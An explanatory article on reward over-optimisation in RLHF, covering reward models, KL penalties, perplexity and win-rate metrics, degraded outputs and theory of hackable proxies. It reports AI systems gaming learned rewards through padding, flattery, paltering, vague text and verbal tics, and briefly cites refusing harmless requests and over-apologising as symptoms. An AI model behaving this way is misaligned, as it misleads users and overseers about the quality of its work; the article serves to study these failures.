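# Reward over-optimisation in RLHF, and whether perplexity or win rates reveal it

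## What is being optimised, and how are perplexity and win rate measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People choose the better of two responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as a good summary or a helpful answer. Because the score only approximates quality, training that optimises for it too heavily leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the text gets worse. Developers often look for signs of trouble in perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and win rate, which measures how often a judge prefers one model's responses to another's. Each term covers several different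 measurements.

Early work on learning from human preferences dealt mostly with control problems in simulated environments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this approach to a language model with 774 million parameters, which they trained to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to write summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to written instructions of all kinds and produced the InstructGPT models. OpenAI later used the same method, with slight changes, to train ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as one of several training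 stages in current practice.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. The model being trained therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

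Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. Stiennon and colleagues used about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who posted it. The InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Imitation teaches a model a lot, but its training objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a slightly different synonym, and it gives bad examples the same weight as good ones. Developers train the model further to address these faults. They keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, and measure how far later training moves the policy from it.

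The next step is to collect comparisons, in which a labeller reads a prompt and two or more responses and picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores and experiments on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful. The labels are still noisy. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

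The reward model turns these picks into a score. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. The link between scores and picks comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

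$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model then means choosing its parameters so that the picks people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

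Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ is the one the labeller rejected. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes.

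This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, and a reward of 3 means little until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero. The loss also constrains scores only on the kinds of response that labellers saw, so the reward model's scores for other kinds are extrapolations.

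### Two ways of pushing on the score

With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning can begin. The policy receives a prompt and generates a complete response, and the reward model gives the response one score. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make responses like the better-scoring ones more probable. Both summarisation teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that restrains how much the policy can change in a single update. The standard objective is

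$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D',\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The policy is $\pi$, the reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $D'$ is a set of prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, with a weight $\beta$ that the developer sets. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less freely it can optimise the score.

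The quantity in that second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. A policy that has shifted to 90% and 10% stands at a divergence of 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.37 nats. Since the average runs over the policy's own responses, the charge is heavy when the policy favours text that the reference model finds very improbable. Dropping responses is cheap by comparison. A policy that gives the same answer every time in this example has moved only log 2, or 0.69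 nats.

In practice, trainers take the log ratio for each sampled response, multiply it by $\beta$ and subtract the result from that response's score, rather than computing the full average. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL term discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and is meant to keep responses close to those the reward model saw in training. In Ziegler and colleagues' story experiments, labellers judged only style, so the team also relied on the KL term to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

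Reinforcement learning is not the only way to push on the same score. In best-of-n sampling the policy stays as it is. For each prompt it generates n responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. The selected responses nevertheless follow a different distribution from the unselected ones, so best-of-n has a KL divergence too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the standard formula

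$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing from 16 responses gives a distance of 1.8 nats, choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9, and choosing from 60,000, the largest number tested, gives about 10. Distance therefore grows slowly with the number of responses, while the compute required grows in proportion to it.

The formula is an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which it is far too high. The same happens with the two-response prompt above. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n samples are that response, which has probability $1/2^n$, so as n grows it almost always returns the better one. The true divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, yet the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing. The error is small when responses are long and varied enough that samples almost never repeat,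 but it can be large for short answers.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and three kinds of failure

Whichever method is used, it optimises the proxy reward, normally the reward model's output. Developers care about the gold reward, the quality that the proxy stands for. People can measure it by judging the responses themselves, but this is expensive. To get enough measurements, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the gold reward, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. Every response then has a known gold score as well as a proxy score. However, "gold" in such experiments means agreement with a larger model, so a response can score well by matching that model's errors.

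People who write about the gap between the two usually cite Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", and the popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version specifies how much pressure is too much or what the collapse looks like.

Over-optimisation is the stage of training or selection when proxy reward keeps rising but gold reward, which rose at first, falls. Establishing that it has occurred requires measuring gold reward at several points in the process.

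Reward hacking means gaining score through a flaw in the reward model. For example, a policy may pad its answers because the labellers tended to pick longer ones. Many writers treat "reward overoptimization" as a synonym or close relative of the term, including Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The distinction is useful because hacking can begin before quality declines. A policy may pad its answers from early in training while the answers still improve on balance, since it is also getting better at other things. The subject here is rewards learned from preferences, but in 2026 news articles mostly use "reward hacking" for agents that cheat on automatically checked tasks, as in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Thaman (2026) uses the term the same way in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

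Over-optimisation is different from ordinary overfitting, although Stiennon and colleagues used the word "overfits" for the downturn they observed. A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. Reward models can overfit their comparisons, which is why trainers commonly train them for only one pass over the data. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy does get better at what it trains on, and would score well on new prompts too. But the score measures the wrong thing, so the usual remedy of testing on held-out data gives no warning if the same reward model does the scoring.

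### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and a scoring model $P$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

Take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average over the tokens, and undo the logarithm with the exponential. Language models minimise the sum in this formula, minus sign included, during ordinary pretraining. With invented probabilities for a four-token text:

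| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Negative log probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| cat | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| sat | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| down | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The last column adds up to 5.52 and averages 1.38, and the exponential of that average gives a perplexity of 3.98. On average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

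Perplexity depends on both the scoring model and the text. If a second model agrees with the first except that it gives "sat" a probability of 0.05, the same four tokens have a perplexity of 7.1. If the first model is kept but "down" is replaced with a word to which it gives a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 17.8. A perplexity figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which model scored which text. Comparisons between scoring models also require that both split text into tokens in the same way, because the average is per token.

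In RLHF, "perplexity" can refer to at least three quantities. The trained policy can score a fixed body of human writing, which tests whether it still predicts ordinary language. The reference model or an outside model can score the policy's responses, which tests whether those responses look ordinary. The policy can also score its own responses, which reflects its entropy, the average unpredictability of its output. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a policy that answers every prompt with the same paragraph has a perplexity near 1 on its own responses but may predict human writing very badly.

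The second and third of these combine into the KL divergence. Splitting the logarithm in its definition gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first part measures how unlikely the policy's responses are under the reference model, and the second, the policy's entropy, measures how unlikely they are under the policy itself. Both are totals per response, whereas perplexity uses an average per token. In the two-response example, the first part is 0.69 nats whatever the policy does, because the reference model gives both responses the same probability. When the policy shifts from an even split to 90% and 10%, all of the 0.37 nats of divergence comes from the fall in the policy's entropy, and the reference model's perplexity on the policy's output does not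 change.

### Win rate

Win rate brings the judge back in. Two models answer the same prompts, a judge compares each pair of responses, and the win rate of the first model is its share of the comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}.$$

If ties count as half a win, a model with 48 wins, 20 ties and 32 losses in 100 comparisons has a win rate of 58%. Counting ties this way ensures that the two models' rates add up to 100% and that a model evenly matched with its opponent gets 50%. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses a different convention. It has the judge compare each pair of responses twice, with their order swapped, discards pairs on which the two verdicts disagree, and gives no credit for ties. If no pairs were discarded, the model above would get a win rate of 48% under this rule,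 below the halfway mark, even though it won 1.5 times as many comparisons as it lost.

The number that such counts estimate appears in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), here for any policy $\pi$:

$$W(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;b\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mu(x,a,b)\big].$$

The function $\mu(x,a,b)$ is the probability that the judge prefers response $a$ to response $b$ on prompt $x$, and $\rho$ is the opponent. This definition of win rate does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, giving each response a single score cannot represent those preferences, but the win rate against a given opponent is still well defined.

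A policy's win rate depends on its opponent. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on 5,000 comparisons to continue stories with positive sentiment. It won 88% of the time against the original language model, 77% against a policy trained on an automatic sentiment classifier, and 48% against a version of itself trained on 20,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same opponent throughout, summaries written by Reddit users. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback won 61% of the time, and a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The two figures are comparable because the opponent and the pool of judges were the same.

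Win rate also has theoretical support. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) holds that an evaluation based only on pairwise preference data should be consistent with both the preferences and how common the prompts and responses are, and proves that only a form of win rate meets both conditions. The proof takes the judge's preferences as given, so it supports win rate as a summary of what a judge likes but does not establish whether the judge likes the right things.

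That judge may be a crowd worker, an expert, a majority vote of several people or another language model, and these judges may disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues and the labellers they had hired each picked the best of four options, the two groups agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, where chance would give 25%. The same labelling company supplied both the training comparisons and the final evaluation verdicts, which the team called "perilous". A high win rate in this setup shows that the policy has fitted those labellers' judgements, including any quirks in how they worked.

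## What goes wrong in the text when a policy is pushed too far?

Too much optimisation damages text in two main ways. It can break the language, so that sentences stop halfway, words are misspelled, and the same stock phrases appear whatever the prompt. It can also produce text that reads well but is padded, evasive, flattering or false. Readers notice broken language at a glance, but they may have to check facts or compare many responses to spot the second kind of damage. Researchers encountered both problems before they used learned reward models, when they trained on hand-written scoring functions.

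### Training on ROUGE and BLEU

ROUGE scores a summary by the words and word sequences it shares with a human-written summary. BLEU does much the same for translations. Both take little compute, and reinforcement learning can optimise either directly.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared three ways of training a model to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles: imitation of human-written summaries, reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the only reward, and a mixture of the two. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

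| Training | ROUGE-1 (single-word overlap) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE score and the lowest human ratings. One sample, about the racing driver Jenson Button missing a Grand Prix, begins with two sentences taken almost word for word from the article. It then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It ends with a lone "And". This summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, against 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same article. The human-written summary contains "Lewis Hamilton has", "race", "in" and "and", so the meaningless fragments add to the overlap.

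The kind of damage depended on the reward formula. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly. Mixing in imitation repaired the grammar, but the mixed model's summary of the Button article still wrongly describes Button as someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain". The imitation model also invented a fact about Button, so the ROUGE reward did not cause every error.

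*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a milder case. Google's researchers trained English-to-French models by imitation and then refined them with reinforcement learning to raise BLEU. For a combination of eight models, the refinement raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average went from 4.46 to 4.44. Translations by people averaged 4.82, so there was still room to improve.

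The paper offers three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people see as quality. A difference of 0.02 is no evidence that the translations got worse, so the result shows a proxy rising without a matching gain in quality as judged by people, which falls short of over-optimisation. The result still made the researchers doubt the method, and they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

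Stiennon and colleagues later compared optimising for ROUGE with optimising for learned rewards. They used best-of-n, sampling up to 2,048 summaries per post (about 6.6 nats) from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and selecting the best according to either ROUGE or one of three reward models. Labellers' preference for the ROUGE-selected summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than their preference for summaries selected by any of the reward models.

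ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but in only about 50%, which is chance level, when both came from a policy trained with human feedback.

Best-of-n can pick a bad summary, but it chooses only from summaries written by the supervised model, so it is much less likely than reinforcement learning to produce broken text.

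### Broken text from a learned reward

A learned reward can be optimised further than ROUGE before quality falls, but a policy can still over-optimise it. Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries from a policy they had over-optimised against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. The policy had reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the reference model, compared with about 10 for the most extreme best-of-n selection that Gao and colleagues tested.

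One of the eight summarises a post by a tenant whose fridge broke a month earlier. The summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", then describes harm to the lease "both financially and relationally thoght wise?" and ends with "pls halp".

The other seven follow nearly the same template, whether the subject is gymnastics, an ex-boyfriend or unemployment. All eight contain "negatively effecting", "dumbass", "pls" and some spelling of "thoghtwise". Six describe someone as acting "stubbornly", and six mention a compromise that someone has already tried. The non-word "postponees" appears in four.

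Even so, Stiennon and colleagues remark that the summaries "still reflect the rough gist of the post". That is a fair description of the summaries about the fridge and the roommate who has been pocketing a guest's rent, but it overstates the accuracy of some others. Where the human-written summary describes a girlfriend who is secretive about her social networks, the policy's summary describes her "obsessively snooping through personal stuff". The broken text therefore also contains errors of content, which would mislead even a reader who worked through the spelling.

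No one has traced these phrases to their source, but a reward model trained on human choices may score them highly because some of the template looks like an exaggeration of a good summary. Many of the posts ask for advice about a conflict. The template has slots for who is at fault, what the writer has tried, what harm has followed and what help the writer wants, all of which a good summary of such a post often includes.

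Tests on the project's reward models support part of this explanation. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where writers don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to them. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary higher only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. But the larger model did worse on repetition. It scored a post's title higher than the same title repeated twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

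The misspellings are harder to explain as exaggerated virtues. The reward model had probably seen few or no words like "postponees" in its training comparisons, so it had to extrapolate their scores. If it scores one of these words too highly, reinforcement learning will make the word more frequent, and the score will stay too high because the reward model is fixed. Lambert gives a simpler example, in which a policy repeats rare tokens because accidents of reward-model training have given them high scores.

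### Fluent damage

Padding is the best-documented form of damage that leaves the text fluent. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edits shortened a summary, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. An appendix gives these figures as 66.0% and 76.2%. It also reports that when the edits lengthened a summary, the reward model favoured the improved version 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%, so the reward model could recognise a better summary but undervalued cuts.

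The policies trained on these rewards wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones. Some of the extra length was an improvement, since labellers also liked the added coverage that a few more words allowed. Length accounted for part of the policies' gain over the human-written summaries, but not most of it. After a statistical correction for length, their win rates against those summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, and the larger policy still won about 65% of the time.

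Later work found heavier padding. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Singhal and colleagues in which responses grew steadily longer during training and filled with repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. Length accounted for a large share of the apparent gains. Models that write out their reasoning before answering may similarly produce repetitive thoughts and pointless self-corrections that look like careful work.

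A policy can stop padding its responses and still get worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have missed both problems.

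In the runs without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty caused the shift. They argue that length and confidence both raise the reward model's score, so when the penalty reduced the gain from length, the policy gained more from sounding confident.

Evasive and misleading language can increase even while evaluators become happier with the responses. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF on four habits: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. On a set of marketplace tasks, RLHF increased all four:

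| Habit | Increase after RLHF |
|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% |

The increases were much smaller on a test of political neutrality, between about 4% and 10%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. These results are clear evidence of a harmful side effect, but because evaluators' satisfaction also rose substantially, they don't on their own show that overall quality had passed its peak.

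The fault may begin in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests reward models on responses altered to be longer, vaguer, more sycophantic, more structured or fuller of jargon, and compares the models' choices with people's. The gap exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon, and was also substantial for length and sycophancy. It was smallest, at about 15%, for structured formatting such as lists, which people tended to like too. Vague text is a particularly awkward exploit because it contains few definite claims that anyone could disprove.

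In other cases the reward model correctly learns what its labellers prefer, but those preferences are flawed. For instance, Ziegler and colleagues' labellers favoured summaries copied from the article. Flattery may have a similar origin, because people tend to choose responses that agree with them. The best-known example is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it was too flattering.

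It is less certain how much of the flattery comes from over-optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF, and describes the evidence as mostly observational. It is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their combination is responsible.

Excessive apologising is a narrower case with a known cause. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep updating the reward model during training. It describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and a policy that exploited this until training collapsed. The paper presents this as a single illustrated case and doesn't report how often the policy apologised or how quickly training collapsed. Lambert lists over-apologising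 among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, along with self-doubt, sycophancy and refusing harmless requests.

### Verbal tics

Some damage leaves the text fluent and is too small to notice in a single response. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates one such tic in unusual detail. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors and became more common in later models.

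The investigators found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in conversations where the user had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model. These conversations produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did.

OpenAI then compared responses to the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI does not say how it built this reward, so it may or may not have come from human comparisons.

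The tic spread beyond the Nerdy personality that earned the reward. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt as in responses with it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples it used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5. This suggests a loop in which the reward makes a phrase more common, the model's responses become training examples, and the next model learns the phrase by imitation. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model had the tic too.

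Labellers can also have preferences so slight that they hardly notice them. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers. One version was only pretrained. The other had further training, including direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained version's output and 51.4 times per million after the further training.

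To test whether people's choices could explain why some words are overused, researchers built 30 pairs of abstracts that matched in length and content but differed in how many of those words they contained. People chose the version with more overused words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

Optimisation can turn a lead that small into a large change in behaviour. As Lamparth and colleagues set out, the policy that exactly maximises the standard RLHF objective is

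$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.524/0.476), or 0.096 points. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the favoured version over the other by 2.6. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used, the factor is about 120. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but the calculation shows how a barely measurable preference can have a large effect on the policy's output.

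The experiment does not settle what caused the overuse, because the two Llama versions also differed in other training. Readers also tended to prefer the wordier version, but when it included "nuanced", only 46.6% chose it. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have begun to notice the word and dislike it. Their evidence supports a general link between preferences and overused words better than it explains the overuse of "nuanced", the most overused word.

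### Which kind is more common now?

In current models, over-optimisation more often leaves the text fluent than makes it unreadable. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues call the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking, and write that failure in large models "rarely looks like total task collapse". They base this on their reading of the literature, not on a count of failed training runs. In the recent cases of the marketplace tasks, the length penalty and the goblins, the models also kept writing readable prose. OpenAI says the goblin habit "crept in subtly", unlike faults that show up as a sudden drop in a test score.

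Selection is probably part of the reason. A developer who sees "pls halp" at the end of every summary will discard that version of the model, so the public mostly sees damage that developers didn't catch. Stiennon and colleagues trained their worst policy to study heavy optimisation and never meant it for users. Broken text remains a risk during training, particularly when the reward model has an exploitable flaw and little keeps the policy close to the reference model.

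## Why does more optimisation eventually lower quality, and when?

A reward model can be wrong without doing any harm. If it scores every response exactly 5 points too high, the highest-scoring response is still the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this kind of constant error to show that optimising an imperfect proxy need not lower quality. How the errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours matters more than whether there are errors. Random errors make the real gain smaller than the gain in score, while errors that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data can turn the gain into a loss.

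### Random errors shrink the gain

Let $X$ be the gold reward of a response and $Z$ the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is $X+Z$. Measure both from their averages, and assume that they are independent and normally distributed. A response can score highly because it is good, because the error happens to favour it, or through some of each, so picking the top scores picks up luck along with quality. Among responses with proxy reward $s$, the expected gold reward is

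$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts $X$ from $X+Z$, which equals the covariance of $X$ and $X+Z$ divided by the variance of $X+Z$. Because $X$ and $Z$ are independent, the covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ and the variance of the sum is $\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)$.

If quality and error have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a real gain in quality, so a proxy gain of 4 yields a gold gain of 2. If the error's variance is three times that of quality, the same proxy gain yields a gold gain of only 1. When both variances are 1, best-of-n needs about 250 responses per prompt to raise the average proxy score by 4.

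Gao and colleagues give this formula and call the effect regressional Goodhart, a name from Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. The same effect makes the top students in one exam do slightly worse, on average, in the next.

The fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. Such random error can waste most of the optimisation, but it can't make the text worse. Gold reward does fall in experiments, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The errors may be heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than in a normal distribution, or they may depend on the kind of response.

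Some dependence is harmless, as when informative answers tend to be long and the reward model learns to score length. A policy trained on this score will write longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this case, classified as causal Goodhart, to look much like random error in their data, because the extra length raises the score without adding quality.

### Leaving the training data can reverse it

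Length harms quality once answers become longer than any the labellers saw. In the invented example below, quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls. The labellers compared answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model fitted a straight line to their preferences.

| Length in words | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 150 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 200 | 4 | 5 |
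| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 0 | 9 |

For answers between 50 and 150 words, the proxy is never off by more than 0.25 and ranks every pair correctly, so it would also get every held-out comparison of the same kind right. When a policy follows the proxy from 100 words to 200, its quality first improves and then drops below the starting point, while its proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues use the example of response length to explain extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves responses out of the range where the proxy tracked quality. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones. Wang and colleagues describe the same mechanism more generally, saying that strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

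Both effects usually operate at once. Early in training, the policy's responses still resemble those labellers compared, so most of the loss in quality comes from random error. As the policy moves away from those responses, the reward model's extrapolations matter more. Quality peaks when the harm from following them cancels the benefit of further optimisation.

### How accurate would a proxy have to be?

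*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which improving a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and a change of policy within the set that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

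Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it rates cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives each room 1 point is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it rates cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

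The robot has only eight possible plans, but a language model can shift its probabilities by any amount, which makes the requirement much stricter. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies includes some policy and every small adjustment of its probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or, uselessly, gives them all the same score.

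Even a reward model that ranks every single response correctly can fail this test. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the gold and proxy rewards both rank response A above B and B above C. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has expected gold and proxy rewards of 1. A policy that always gives B has an expected gold reward of 0.9 and an expected proxy reward of 1.5. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward, even though both rewards rank the responses in the same order. This happens because expected reward is an average weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order.

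The general proof also relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action, which means that policies of equal value lie on parallel lines or planes. Unless the proxy's lines or planes are parallel to those of the true reward, they cross, and a small step from a crossing point can raise one reward while lowering the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't prevent this, because that set also contains small adjustments in every direction.

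For finite sets of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies nearly always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result also requires that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line. The paper also derives the impossibility result as a special case of a broader theorem.

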